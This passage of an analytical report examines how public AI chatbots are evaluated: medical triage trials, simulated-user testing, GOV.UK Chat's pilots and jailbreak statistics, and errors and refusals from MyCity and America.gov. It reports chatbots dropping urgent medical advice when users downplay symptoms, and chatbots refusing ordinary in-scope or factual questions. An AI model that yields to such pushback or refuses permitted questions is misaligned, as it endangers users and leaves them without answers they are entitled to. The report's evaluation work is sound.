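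Newer models have not always done better at choosing the level of care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 comparison, tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models showed no overall improvement over older ones. Reasoning models did get better at recognising cases that people could treat at home. The comparison involved no human users, and much stronger models have come out since.

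The patients in the Oxford trial were also invented. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, points out that people may use a chatbot differently when they ask about their own health. Results with real patients could be better or worse. A real patient can answer questions that a scenario about an imaginary headache doesn't cover, but may also be frightened or have reasons to play the symptoms down.

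OpenAI made a different objection to a later study of ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service. The company said the study didn't reflect typical use, because people are meant to keep talking to the chatbot and give it more context (Advisory Board, 2026). The Oxford participants could do that, but with old models. Researchers would need to test a current model with real people in free conversation to meet both objections. In the Advisory Board article, John Mafi, a primary care physician at UCLA Health, called for controlled trials before companies launch tools like this.

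At least one larger trial has finished since the Oxford researchers collected their data. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, led by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people and ended in July 2025. According to Veeva's page on the trial, participants used either the Chinese model DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine. The researchers planned to compare participants' answers with their first guesses, with the model's answers alone and with doctors' decisions. Recording the first guess is useful because it can show whether people abandon a correct answer after using a chatbot. But this trial, too, tested a model from early 2025.

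### Simulated users as a substitute

A deployer can't recruit a thousand people for every update, but it can have a second language model play the patient. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) did this in *SIM-UT* for three health chatbots on WhatsApp. In South Africa, one helps teachers and parents recognise hearing problems in children. In Kenya, one coaches women who have diabetes or are at risk of it, including during pregnancy. In India, one decides whether people can safely join an exercise programme for lung disease. Some of the team work for UserTrace, the company behind the simulation method, and others for the organisations that run the chatbots, so they had an interest in good results.

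Each simulated user combined a persona with a scenario. The persona might be a Kenyan woman who can't afford the brown rice the chatbot keeps recommending. The scenario gave the user a reason to write and symptoms to reveal gradually over up to ten turns. Local staff compared the personas with real conversations until they found them realistic. Language models playing patients are unrealistically cooperative by default, so the team had to instruct the simulated users to push back. Another language model then graded the conversations against rules written by local experts. Mittal and colleagues ran each chatbot on two models: MedGemma, an open model adapted for medicine, and either ChatGPT or Claude.

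The most serious problem appeared only after several turns. The chatbots recognised an emergency at first, but stopped treating it as one when the user played down the symptoms without adding any new medical information. When a woman 32 weeks pregnant said her baby was moving less, the Kenyan chatbot treated this as urgent. She then said that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot, and the chatbot agreed that this could be normal. It also reassured a woman who was bleeding at 18 weeks, and in South Africa a chatbot accepted that a child with signs of meningitis might simply be getting better. Both the medical model and the general-purpose ones did this. As with NPR's election questions, grading only the first reply would have missed the problem.

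User feedback would probably not reveal the problem either. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which people rated agreeable answers as better and more trustworthy.

The teams rewrote the chatbots' instructions, but some failures came from the software around the model. In Kenya, the software could end a conversation when the user wrote "thanks", even if the chatbot had just raised an urgent concern. After flagging a case for a clinician, the software sent the user back to the main menu. One simulated mother then wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby, but she was already at the menu, so neither the model nor a person saw the message. The software's list of emergencies also omitted pregnancy emergencies. In the transcripts, all of these failures looked like bad judgement by the model. The team found the causes by checking which actions the software had taken. A deployer that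 reads only transcripts could waste weeks rewriting instructions that didn't cause the failures.

After the changes, the Kenyan chatbot held firm in all 9 scenarios in which the user played down an emergency, up from 2 before. In one conversation, it kept telling the woman who was bleeding to go to hospital as she gave six excuses, including that her partner was at work and that she didn't want to waste the doctors' time. In India, the share of correct decisions rose from 86% to 92%, and the chatbot no longer admitted anyone who should have been excluded or referred.

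These numbers are small, and the teams had already seen many of the scenarios when they made the changes. If the Kenyan chatbot passed nine independent scenarios, its true failure rate on similar ones could be as high as 28%. The Indian set had 36 cases that the chatbot should not have admitted, so even if it wrongly admitted none, its true error rate on such cases could be as high as about 8%. Mittal and colleagues also added scenarios between rounds, so their before-and-after scores aren't directly comparable. In the first three Kenyan rounds, the chatbot carried over memories from one simulated user to the next, and once addressed a farmer as a new mother.

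One repair only partly worked. After the changes, the South African chatbot refused seven times to say that the child with signs of meningitis could wait until morning. But it never advised anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon, although the child needed immediate care.

Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that real people vary more than any set of personas and have longer, messier conversations. In Kenya and South Africa, a single clinician in each country decided the correct answers. In Kenya, the clinical lead and the evaluation team disagreed about how badly the chatbot had handled one case of bleeding. The same version of Claude played the users and graded the conversations. In India it sometimes graded a chatbot that also ran on Claude, though there it only compared the chatbot's decisions with labels that physiotherapists had set beforehand.

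Simulation is therefore good at finding faults but much weaker at predicting how people will fare. The Oxford researchers also tried simulated patients, but EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that these did not predict how poorly real people would do. In Raman and colleagues' terms, a realistic simulated user can help with the 31 points that come from wording and conversation, but it can't replace a study of the other 30. Mittal and colleagues' grader scored what the chatbot wrote, so a conversation would count as a success even if a real woman stayed at home after reading the same six warnings.

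However, simulation takes far less time than a trial. One round took a few hours, while Mittal and colleagues estimate that testing by hand would have taken weeks or months. This makes it practical to repeat the simulation whenever the maker updates the model. Mittal and colleagues recommend doing so, and also monitoring real conversations after launch.

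## GOV.UK Chat: a public chatbot piloted before launch

More than 10,000 people tried GOV.UK Chat in pilots before the British government opened it to the public in May 2026. The Government Digital Service (GDS) calls the pilots the government's biggest public test of generative AI to date, and has published their methods and main results. The results show roughly how often the chatbot answers and how often it is right, but not which answers were wrong. Within weeks of the launch, tax specialists and journalists were finding incorrect answers.

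### From prototype to launch

GDS built a first prototype in July 2023 and tested it with users that November. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, and 80% of the answers were accurate, according to a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Red-teaming then exposed problems that GDS didn't think it could fix by rewriting the model's instructions. In July 2024, it decided to have a language model check every answer before the user saw it (*Output guardrails*, GDS, 2024). GDS chose a single check for all kinds of bad answer, rather than one for each, because this was faster and cheaper and the live pilot was approaching. For a closed pilot, the team accepted that some bad answers would get through. It planned to watch more closely for good answers that the check wrongly blocked.

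The web pilot opened in November 2024 to up to 15,000 people. It covered business rules and support, including tax, according to *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* (2024) by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. In total, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that some people got no answer because they phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence. GDS then enabled the chatbot to ask clarifying questions. Other people wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, which the chatbot doesn't offer.

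The second pilot took place inside the GOV.UK app in October 2025. DSIT planned for up to 2,000 users over four weeks, but only 641 took part, and they asked 2,670 questions. Participants got the app through TestFlight, Apple's system for testing unfinished apps, so the pilot didn't include Android users.

On 26 March 2026, GDS made the chatbot available to the app's users without announcing it. Over the next seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions. GDS announced the public launch on 14 May in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), which said performance had matched the recent pilot but gave no new accuracy figure. In August, GDS still called the chatbot experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

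The larger pilot is the less useful of the two for judging the current chatbot, because it tested an earlier version, mostly on business questions. The launched chatbot also answers questions about childcare, benefits and pensions. On those subjects, most of the published evidence from real users before the soft launch comes from the 641 people in the app pilot.

### How a question gets an answer, or doesn't

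GOV.UK Chat answers only from guidance published on GOV.UK, so it can't answer questions that the guidance doesn't cover. It can answer fewer tax questions than this may suggest, because it doesn't use the detailed manuals of HMRC, the tax authority (Tax Adviser, *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026).

In question routing, the sorting step before the search, the model can also decline to give advice or ask the user to clarify the question. GDS leaves this choice to the model instead of writing fixed rules. If the model misclassifies an ordinary question as a request for advice, the user may get a refusal even though GOV.UK has a page with the answer.

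When the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and directs the user to the most relevant page. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. People in the pilot were more satisfied with faster answers, so GDS is considering showing the first part while the model writes the rest. But users could then read text that the guardrail on outgoing answers had not checked, so GDS would first have to redesign some of its safeguards.

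GDS has also ruled out fixes aimed at particular questions. The guidance runs to hundreds of thousands of pages, so every improvement has to work across all of it. This is sensible, since thousands of small patches would be very hard to maintain, but a wrong answer someone has reported may stay wrong until a general improvement happens to correct it.

### What 90% accuracy means

During the web pilot, 99 people each attempted five timed tasks, 15 kept diaries for a week, and 576 completed surveys. GDS also scored 1,084 questions and answers by hand. For the app pilot, it reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions (those covered by government guidance).

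In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. GDS lists only 45 survey responses for that pilot. If the percentages come from those responses, the 95% confidence interval for the 73% figure is roughly 59% to 84%. The people who responded may also not be typical users. The share who found the chatbot useful was about the same as in 2023, when more of its answers were wrong.

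The accuracy score rose from 76% at GDS's earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS credits its data scientists and better models. The size of the improvement is uncertain because GDS doesn't say whether it used the same questions and marking both times, and the minister gave a figure of 80% for the 2023 test.

Subject experts and automated tools count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS says answers that fail often address only part of the question.

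GDS doesn't state outright which questions the 90% covers, but another of its figures makes this fairly clear. The chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions, so it can't be answering 90% of them accurately. The 90% must be a share of the answers it gives, unless GDS counts some refusals as accurate or took the two figures from different sets of questions. On that reading, 1,000 in-scope questions would yield:

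| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| A fully accurate answer | 792 |
| An answer with something wrong or missing | 88 |
| No answer | 120 |

About 79% of in-scope questions therefore get a fully accurate answer. The 120 unanswered questions are a nuisance, but the users who asked them know they have to look elsewhere. The 88 flawed answers are more likely to do harm, because the user may not notice anything wrong.

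If the 90% comes from the app pilot's review, its 95% confidence interval is only about 88% to 92%. Differences in accuracy between topics could matter much more than this sampling error. If a quarter of the answers were about tax and 75% of those were accurate, compared with 95% of the rest, the overall figure would still be 90%. GDS publishes no breakdown by topic, although tax was one of the three subjects most in demand after the soft launch.

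At the pilot's rates, the 15,000 questions asked during the soft launch would have produced up to about 1,300 flawed answers, or fewer if many questions were out of scope. GDS launched knowing that roughly one answer in ten fell short of its standard, so outside testers were bound to find flawed ones.

### The 508 jailbreak attempts

GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots and reported that its guardrails stopped all of them. By the rule of three, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 0.6% (3/508), with 95% confidence.

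If the 508 attempts were really 50 different tricks that people repeated with small changes, the upper limit would be closer to 6%.

The limit also applies only to people like those in the pilots. Many were probably curious members of the public who tried something once or twice. A skilled attacker can study each refusal and adjust the next attempt. Refusal training makes a forbidden answer less likely but doesn't rule it out. Before the web pilot, DSIT acknowledged that internal testing had produced jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute later tested the app version, which also went through a separate security check. Both assessments found it resilient overall but included a warning that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

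Attackers may also learn more about the system than pilot users knew. GDS publishes much of the chatbot's code but keeps the model's instructions private. In *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, GDS says its testing showed that these instructions would give a malicious person a significant advantage. If they leaked, the pilots' clean record would be a poor guide to the chatbot's safety afterwards.

GDS also doesn't explain how it counted the 508 attempts. If it used the incoming guardrail's own "pass" or "fail" verdicts, it counted only the attempts that the guardrail caught, and the success rate would be zero by definition. If those 508 were 95% of all attempts, for instance, about 27 more would have got past the guardrail, though the outgoing check might have stopped some of them.

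Someone would have to read conversations that the guardrail passed to find the jailbreak attempts it missed. GDS scored 1,084 questions and answers from the web pilot by hand. Even if none contained a successful jailbreak, up to about 0.3% of the pilot's 23,838 questions, or 66, could have.

A successful jailbreak would mostly embarrass the government, because the chatbot can't change anyone's records or make a payment. Ordinary users are much more likely to come across a flawed answer than a jailbreak. Jailbreaks would matter more if GDS goes ahead with its experiments on agents that carry out tasks for users.

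### Ordinary tax questions after the launch

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, asked the chatbot some common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers.

The chatbot answered one question well, about whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to fill in a tax return. It correctly gave the threshold of £10,000 in savings income and added that other circumstances might still require a return.

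Another answer wrongly said that no capital gains tax would arise if somebody gave a house to their sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If the owner had bought the house for £150,000 and it was now worth £250,000, they could owe tax on the £100,000 gain.

The third answer was right for some people. A person with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to give back their winter fuel payment, and the chatbot began with a confident no. People must repay it if their total taxable income is above £35,000, so a pensioner who also earned £2,500 from a part-time job would have to repay it. The answer later suggested checking the threshold, but someone who read only the first line would have missed this.

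LITRG found lower accuracy than the official 90%, but it acknowledges that its sample was much smaller than GDS's and covered only tax, and it doesn't give the number of questions. A small sample can't establish that accuracy is lower. If LITRG had asked 20 questions and found 5 wrong answers, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 9% to 49%, which includes GDS's 10%. The individual errors are still useful evidence because many people are likely to ask these questions.

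Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, got refusals instead. When she asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, the chatbot said it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On the third attempt, it said its response had not met the content guidelines and suggested rephrasing the question. She then asked how to reduce the value of the estate for inheritance tax purposes, and it still refused.

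The third message suggests that the model wrote an answer and the outgoing guardrail blocked it. Blocking it may have been right, since a question about reducing one's own tax bill is close to a request for advice, but Flanagan got no answer. If GDS treats such questions as out of scope, these refusals don't count against its 88% answer rate, so users may be refused more often than that rate suggests.

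Flanagan also asked about tax on rental income. The chatbot correctly explained the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the deadline for registering. It left out that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses, and that mortgage interest is not a simple deductible expense. It also didn't mention Making Tax Digital, the new reporting system that applies to landlords earning more than £50,000. When Flanagan asked about that system directly, the chatbot explained it in detail, but somebody who didn't already know about the system wouldn't have thought to ask.

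According to Which?, a taxpayer who acts on a wrong answer from the chatbot still owes the tax and may have to pay a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own wrong advice if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and enforcing the law would be extremely unfair. This exception is unlikely to cover the chatbot's answers, because the app repeatedly shows users reminders to check the official guidance.

### How true statements can mislead

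Many government rules set out who qualifies and then make exceptions. An answer that leaves out an exception may contain only true statements and will be right for most people, but it will be wrong for anyone the exception covers.

The way the chatbot finds its material can easily lead to this kind of error. A general rule and its exception may be on separate pages, or under different headings and so in separate passages. The exception may also use a technical term that doesn't appear in the user's question. If the search returns only the general rule, the model can summarise it faithfully and still mislead the user.

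A missing exception can do as much harm as an invented fact, but some of GDS's measures would not detect one. If an ideal answer contains four facts and the chatbot gives three of them but leaves out the exception, it still gets full marks for groundedness and factual precision, because everything it wrote comes from the guidance. Its factual recall is 75%, but would be 100% if the person who wrote the ideal answer had also forgotten the exception. GDS also treats completeness as a separate criterion, which makes its 90% more meaningful than a simple check for false statements.

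LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* describes a test by Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates. Neidle asked whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect eligibility for tax-free childcare. The chatbot said it would not, because the scheme had no upper income limit. The limit is £100,000 for each parent, as a Treasury minister confirmed in a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Childcare* (2025).

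The conclusion could still have been right. *The model is not the service* (2026), an essay by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, notes that parents lose eligibility only when their adjusted net income, which is not the same as salary, is over £100,000. A rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would take someone exactly to the limit, and another pound of income would take them over it. The essay's version of the chatbot's answer is milder than LBC's. In it, the chatbot said that no limit affected the person at that level, leaving out the £100,000 limit rather than denying that there was one. A parent who read either version could decide not to reduce their taxable income and lose the childcare support.

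People near a threshold also have the most reason to ask about it. A parent earning £40,000 is unlikely to wonder whether a small pay rise will end their childcare support. If 2% of parents are close to the limit but half of those who ask about it are, an omission that looks minor in the guidance will affect a large share of the people who read the answer.

The links under each answer are of limited help, because a page that the search missed probably won't be among them. It would be better for the chatbot to ask for the missing fact or state the condition at the start. "Only if your total taxable income is above £35,000" would have been a better first line for the pensioner than "No". GDS added clarifying questions to deal with ambiguous wording, but Neidle's question was clear. It lacked a fact about the person, and the chatbot would have needed the rule to identify that fact as missing.

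### General-purpose models without GOV.UK's pages

GDS says that GOV.UK Chat outperforms widely used consumer chatbots on government questions, but it gives no figures for those chatbots. The closest public comparison comes from the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) created 22,066 question-and-answer pairs from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. A language model wrote the pairs in the style of posts on forums such as Reddit, varying the supposed user's age, education and region.

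They tested 11 models, none of which could search GOV.UK. Seven answered 7,355 of the questions, and four OpenAI models answered a sample of 500. Another language model split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. The score combines precision (the share of claims that the expected answer supports) with recall (the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, up to a maximum of 1):

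score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an answer makes 10 claims, 6 of them supported, and the expected answer has 8 facts, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and the score is about 0.67.

Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, but individual answers varied widely. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, so the lower half of its answers must have averaged about 0.64. The Open Data Institute's examples of serious errors include Qwen3-32B's false statement to a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, and Llama 3.1 8B's statement that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order.

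The models almost never abstained. The highest abstention rate in the main test was 1.4%, and many of those abstentions may not have been real, because the tool that detected them wrongly flagged about 0.7% of valid answers. GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. GDS decided that giving no answer is better than giving a misleading one, which accounts for some of the difference.

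Asking for shorter answers could make omissions worse. When Majithia and colleagues showed the models three example exchanges, six models wrote shorter answers, and five of those six scored lower, mostly by small amounts. A deployer that wants brief answers should still check whether its chatbot shortens them by leaving out exceptions.

These scores can't be compared directly with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, because an average score of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of answers were fully accurate. The recall formula also counts the supported claims in an answer without checking which of the expected facts they cover, so an answer could repeat the general rule several times, leave out the exception and still get full marks for recall. Conversely, a true claim counts as unsupported if the expected answer doesn't mention it. The models are also old now, and several were small. Testing GOV.UK Chat and current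 models on the same questions, with experts marking the answers, would give a proper comparison.

### Is it better than phoning?

The government argues that people should compare the chatbot with the help they would otherwise get. Ian Murray, then minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", LBC reports. The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), says that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions, and that helplines will remain for those who need them.

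The principle is reasonable, because advisers make mistakes too and people who give up after a long wait get no answer. It would be odd to withhold a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten if the helpline is wrong one time in five. But the launch material contains no accuracy figure for helplines, so it doesn't support Murray's claim.

Bearing & Course Advisory's essay argues that a chatbot's answer is not equivalent to an adviser's. An adviser can ask for a missing detail, open the caller's record or pass a difficult case to a specialist. The chatbot's accuracy score covers only the answer it wrote. But a fair comparison also has to include the callers who never reach an adviser. Suppose 850 of 1,000 callers get through and advisers answer 95% of them accurately. About 808 people then get an accurate answer, only slightly more than the chatbot's 792. If advisers are right 90% of the time,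 the number is 765, which is lower than the chatbot's. These helpline figures are invented, but they show that waiting times and accuracy both matter.

Researchers could get the accuracy figure by phoning helplines with prepared questions, putting the same questions to the chatbot, and having experts mark transcripts of both without knowing which was which. The callers would need realistic personal details so that advisers got credit for asking good follow-up questions. Distinguishing 90% accuracy from 85% would take about 700 questions for each service. The experts should also record how much harm each error would do, because a wrong tax bill matters more than a wrong opening time.

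Accuracy is only part of the comparison, because people may misread an accurate answer or act on only its first line, as the Oxford trial found with medical advice. To measure what happens to callers, a department could randomly offer some the chatbot first and put others straight through to an adviser. It could then check how many in each group had to call again, and how many later filed a correct return or claimed the right benefit.

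This is worth doing because of the scale. If half of 100,000 daily calls moved to the chatbot and it performed as it did in the pilots, it would give about 39,600 fully accurate answers and 4,400 flawed ones a day, and leave 6,000 questions unanswered. GDS is already working on handing users over to departmental staff when the chatbot can't help. Those staff could record what the chatbot had told each person and whether it was right. The records would over-represent conversations that had gone badly, but they would show GDS which mistakes people were acting on.

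## MyCity and America.gov: public chatbots corrected after launch

GDS piloted GOV.UK Chat for more than a year before opening it to the public. New York City and the US federal government opened their chatbots, MyCity and America.gov, to everyone with very little published evidence of testing, and reporters soon found serious errors in both. New York spent about two years correcting MyCity and then closed it. America.gov has been open since September 2026.

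### MyCity's legal advice

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help people start and run businesses. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and the NYC Mayor's Office (2023) promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The city called the chatbot a pilot, but anyone could use it. Two years later, the city's technology office gave auditors a one-page summary of a test from 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The auditors couldn't tell from the summary whether the test had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

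Five months after the launch, reporters at The Markup, a technology news site, asked the chatbot the sort of questions a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published in March 2024, describes several wrong answers. The chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, but state labour law forbids this in the New York State Senate's *Section 196-D Gratuities*. It also said that a restaurant could refuse cash because no city regulation required it to accept cash. A 2020 city law does require it, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments* lists only narrow exceptions, such as a shop with a machine that converts cash to a prepaid card.

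The third answer was that landlords didn't have to accept tenants with housing vouchers. According to the NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Source of income discrimination*, landlords may not turn tenants away for paying with vouchers. The Markup mentions one minor exception, for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives.

Several of GOV.UK Chat's errors left out an exception, whereas MyCity got the general rules wrong. MyCity's model may have guessed when its search found nothing relevant, and so said that no rule existed. This explanation is unconfirmed because neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered questions about the cause, according to the Indian news site ThePrint.

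The MyCity chatbot once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers. When ten Markup staff members then asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. If those ten answers were independent, the true error rate for this question was at least about 74%, with 95% confidence.

### Two years of fixes

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. Within days, the city labelled it a "beta product" and told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. But according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), when the chatbot was asked whether people could use it for professional business advice, it replied that they could. ThePrint found that it was still wrong about cash and gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour instead of $16. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, describes new errors,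 including an answer that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

That summer the city replaced the underlying model, GPT-3.5, with GPT-4. It also made the chatbot decline questions outside its purpose, the city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, told a City Council hearing in September (citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024)). Fraser said the city had checked every time users had asked the questions in the press reports and had found few problems beyond the reported ones. This gives some reassurance, but only about those questions. At the same hearing, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said people had received inaccurate information about starting a business and finding permits as recently as the week before.

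In March 2025 the city widened the chatbot's scope from business to city services in general. The auditors tested it later that year and found it still inconsistent. When they asked where a restaurant could put its trash, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors put the words in a more usual order. Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors worried that these inconsistencies would particularly affect people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

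Many of the failures were now refusals. One of the city's own weekly reports listed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, but it had failed to answer 23 of them, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. It also turned away questions about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, replying that it covered only New York City government topics, even though all three are such topics. The limits the city added in 2024 may have caused some of these refusals, but the audit doesn't establish the cause.

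In its reply, published with the audit (New York City Comptroller, 2025), the technology office disputed the auditors' account and claimed an accuracy rate of 95% to 99%, with negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses. Both figures depend heavily on the denominator. For accuracy, the office had divided by the number of prompts "recorded", which was smaller than the number of questions asked. Dividing by all the questions, the auditors got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025.

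The auditors found that 50 of the 70 user ratings in July and August, or 71%, were negative. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in those months, so about 2.3% of questions received a negative rating. The 71% probably overstates dissatisfaction, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating. The 2.3% is a worse measure, because it counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The city would have had a much better measure than either if specialists had graded a random sample of the chatbot's answers.

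In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The decision was partly about money, because Mamdani was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap. But the chatbot had also never left beta testing, and officials had told the auditors they had no plans to change that.

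### America.gov's health answers

America.gov, a much larger project, opened on 29 September 2026. An executive order signed that day makes it the single point of entry for many federal services online. People can ask it how to replace a Social Security card or get a child's passport, and it directs them to the right place. It runs on Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok and draws on about 29,000 government websites, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. The White House's National Design Studio built it, and GSA runs it.

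The government appears to have published nothing about how it tested America.gov before launch. GSA did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the chatbot's guardrails, according to *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026). Tests by outsiders are therefore the main public evidence of how well it works.

The physician Céline Gounder asked the chatbot 37 health questions for CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. The chatbot did well on emergencies. For chest pain with a numb left arm, it began with "Call 9-1-1 now", and for a toddler who had swallowed blood pressure pills, it put Poison Control's number first. It also explained when people can enrol in Medicare's drug plans and how to appeal a Medicaid decision. It correctly said that raw milk is no healthier than pasteurised milk, and its answers in Spanish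 matched those in English.

The chatbot gave wrong answers about the hepatitis B vaccine. In December 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending a dose for every newborn. A federal judge paused that change in March 2026, which restored the recommendation while the government appealed. Gounder asked about the newborn dose in three different ways, and each time the chatbot used the December guidance without mentioning the court order. When she asked how it chose between conflicting pages, it replied that it gave priority to the agency that runs the programme and then to "the most recent official source". This rule is usually sensible, but it fails when a court has suspended the newest guidance.

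The chatbot gave an outdated answer about insulin, saying that most Medicare drug plans cap the price at $35 a month and that users should check whether their plan was participating. This describes a voluntary pilot from 2021, which about 38% of plans joined. A 2022 law extended the cap to all Medicare drug plans, but someone whose plan wasn't in the pilot might conclude from the answer that they had to pay more. Here the chatbot gave a rule that a newer one had replaced, so instructing it to give recent pages less weight would not fix both errors.

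At the launch, the government's chief design officer, Joe Gebbia, described the chatbot as trained on "one official source of truth". But official sources conflict on vaccines and autism. In November 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had one CDC page changed to cast doubt on the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. Other CDC pages still say that studies find no link. The chatbot pointed out the conflict and quoted both versions. Its answer accurately described the government's pages, but a parent who wanted to know what the research shows could easily conclude that the question was open.

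Gounder did not report how many of the 37 answers were right, and several questions concerned subjects on which official sources conflict, so the test can't provide an error rate for everyday questions. Blaze News' *Taxes, licenses, benefits* (2026), published on 7 October, covers more ordinary questions. The chatbot gave the outlet's reporter the tax deadline, links for free filing, and lists of documents to bring when applying for a driving licence. Its coverage had a gap on which states require a Social Security number to renew one, but it acknowledged the uncertainty, which was better than guessing.

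### Election answers that became refusals

On launch day, some of America.gov's answers contradicted President Trump. When asked whether there had been widespread voter fraud in 2020, the chatbot replied that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". The news agency AFP wrote in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings.

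At about 9:15 a.m. on 30 September, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won the 2020 election. It gave similar replies about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and about Barack Obama's birthplace. But a colleague in Arkansas got the election result, and by the time Axios published the story that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers again. AFP found that the chatbot still contradicted Trump's claims about inflation that day. Business Today's *Trump launches redesigned America.gov with AI chatbot* reports that it also refused to say whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, both matters of public record.

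The White House told Axios that the site "will continue to be updated" to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". It gave CBS News the same statement in response to Gounder's health questions. It didn't say in the statement whether anyone had changed the chatbot's instructions.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, offered Axios several innocent explanations. A model may answer a question about an election on one try and refuse it on the next because the question is close to what the model treats as "too political". Gemini and Grok may also have different thresholds for what is too political. America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours, so a user may receive a copy of an earlier reply. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be the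 cause but said the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or the president's party wants.

The answers came back within hours. A temporary new instruction or any of Nesting's explanations would account for that, but a permanent instruction alone would not.

### When a deployer changes what a chatbot will answer

Whatever happened on 30 September, a deployer can change a chatbot's scope overnight without changing the model, by rewriting the standing instructions, tightening a guardrail or removing pages from the search. Test results from before the change then apply to the earlier system, as they do after a model update.

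Outsiders can detect such a change by repeating their questions. If a chatbot refuses a borderline question half the time, one answer on Tuesday followed by one refusal on Wednesday would happen by chance 25% of the time, so it is hardly any evidence of a change. Ten answers on Tuesday followed by ten refusals on Wednesday would happen by chance about once in a million times, and even less often at any other constant refusal rate. Ten tries within two hours might all return the same stored answer and count as only one test, so testers would have to spread out their tries or vary the wording.

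The deployer could publish a dated log of changes to the chatbot's scope, showing who made each change and why. GDS keeps GOV.UK Chat's instructions private for security reasons, but a deployer could leave the instructions out of the log and still record that the chatbot had stopped answering questions about past elections.

A broader rule about what to refuse can also remove useful answers. If a chatbot declines anything that looks political, it may turn away somebody who asks whether a new law has changed their Medicaid cover. An accuracy figure can hide this loss, as in this invented example with 1,000 questions:

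| | Before the change | After stricter refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 850 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 50 |
| No answer | 50 | 250 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 89% | 93% |

The change halves the wrong answers and raises the accuracy figure, but 150 fewer people get a right answer. The trade-off may be worth it for questions about drug doses but probably isn't for questions about office opening hours. Comparing the two versions question by question would show the drop in right answers.

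### The case for correcting in public

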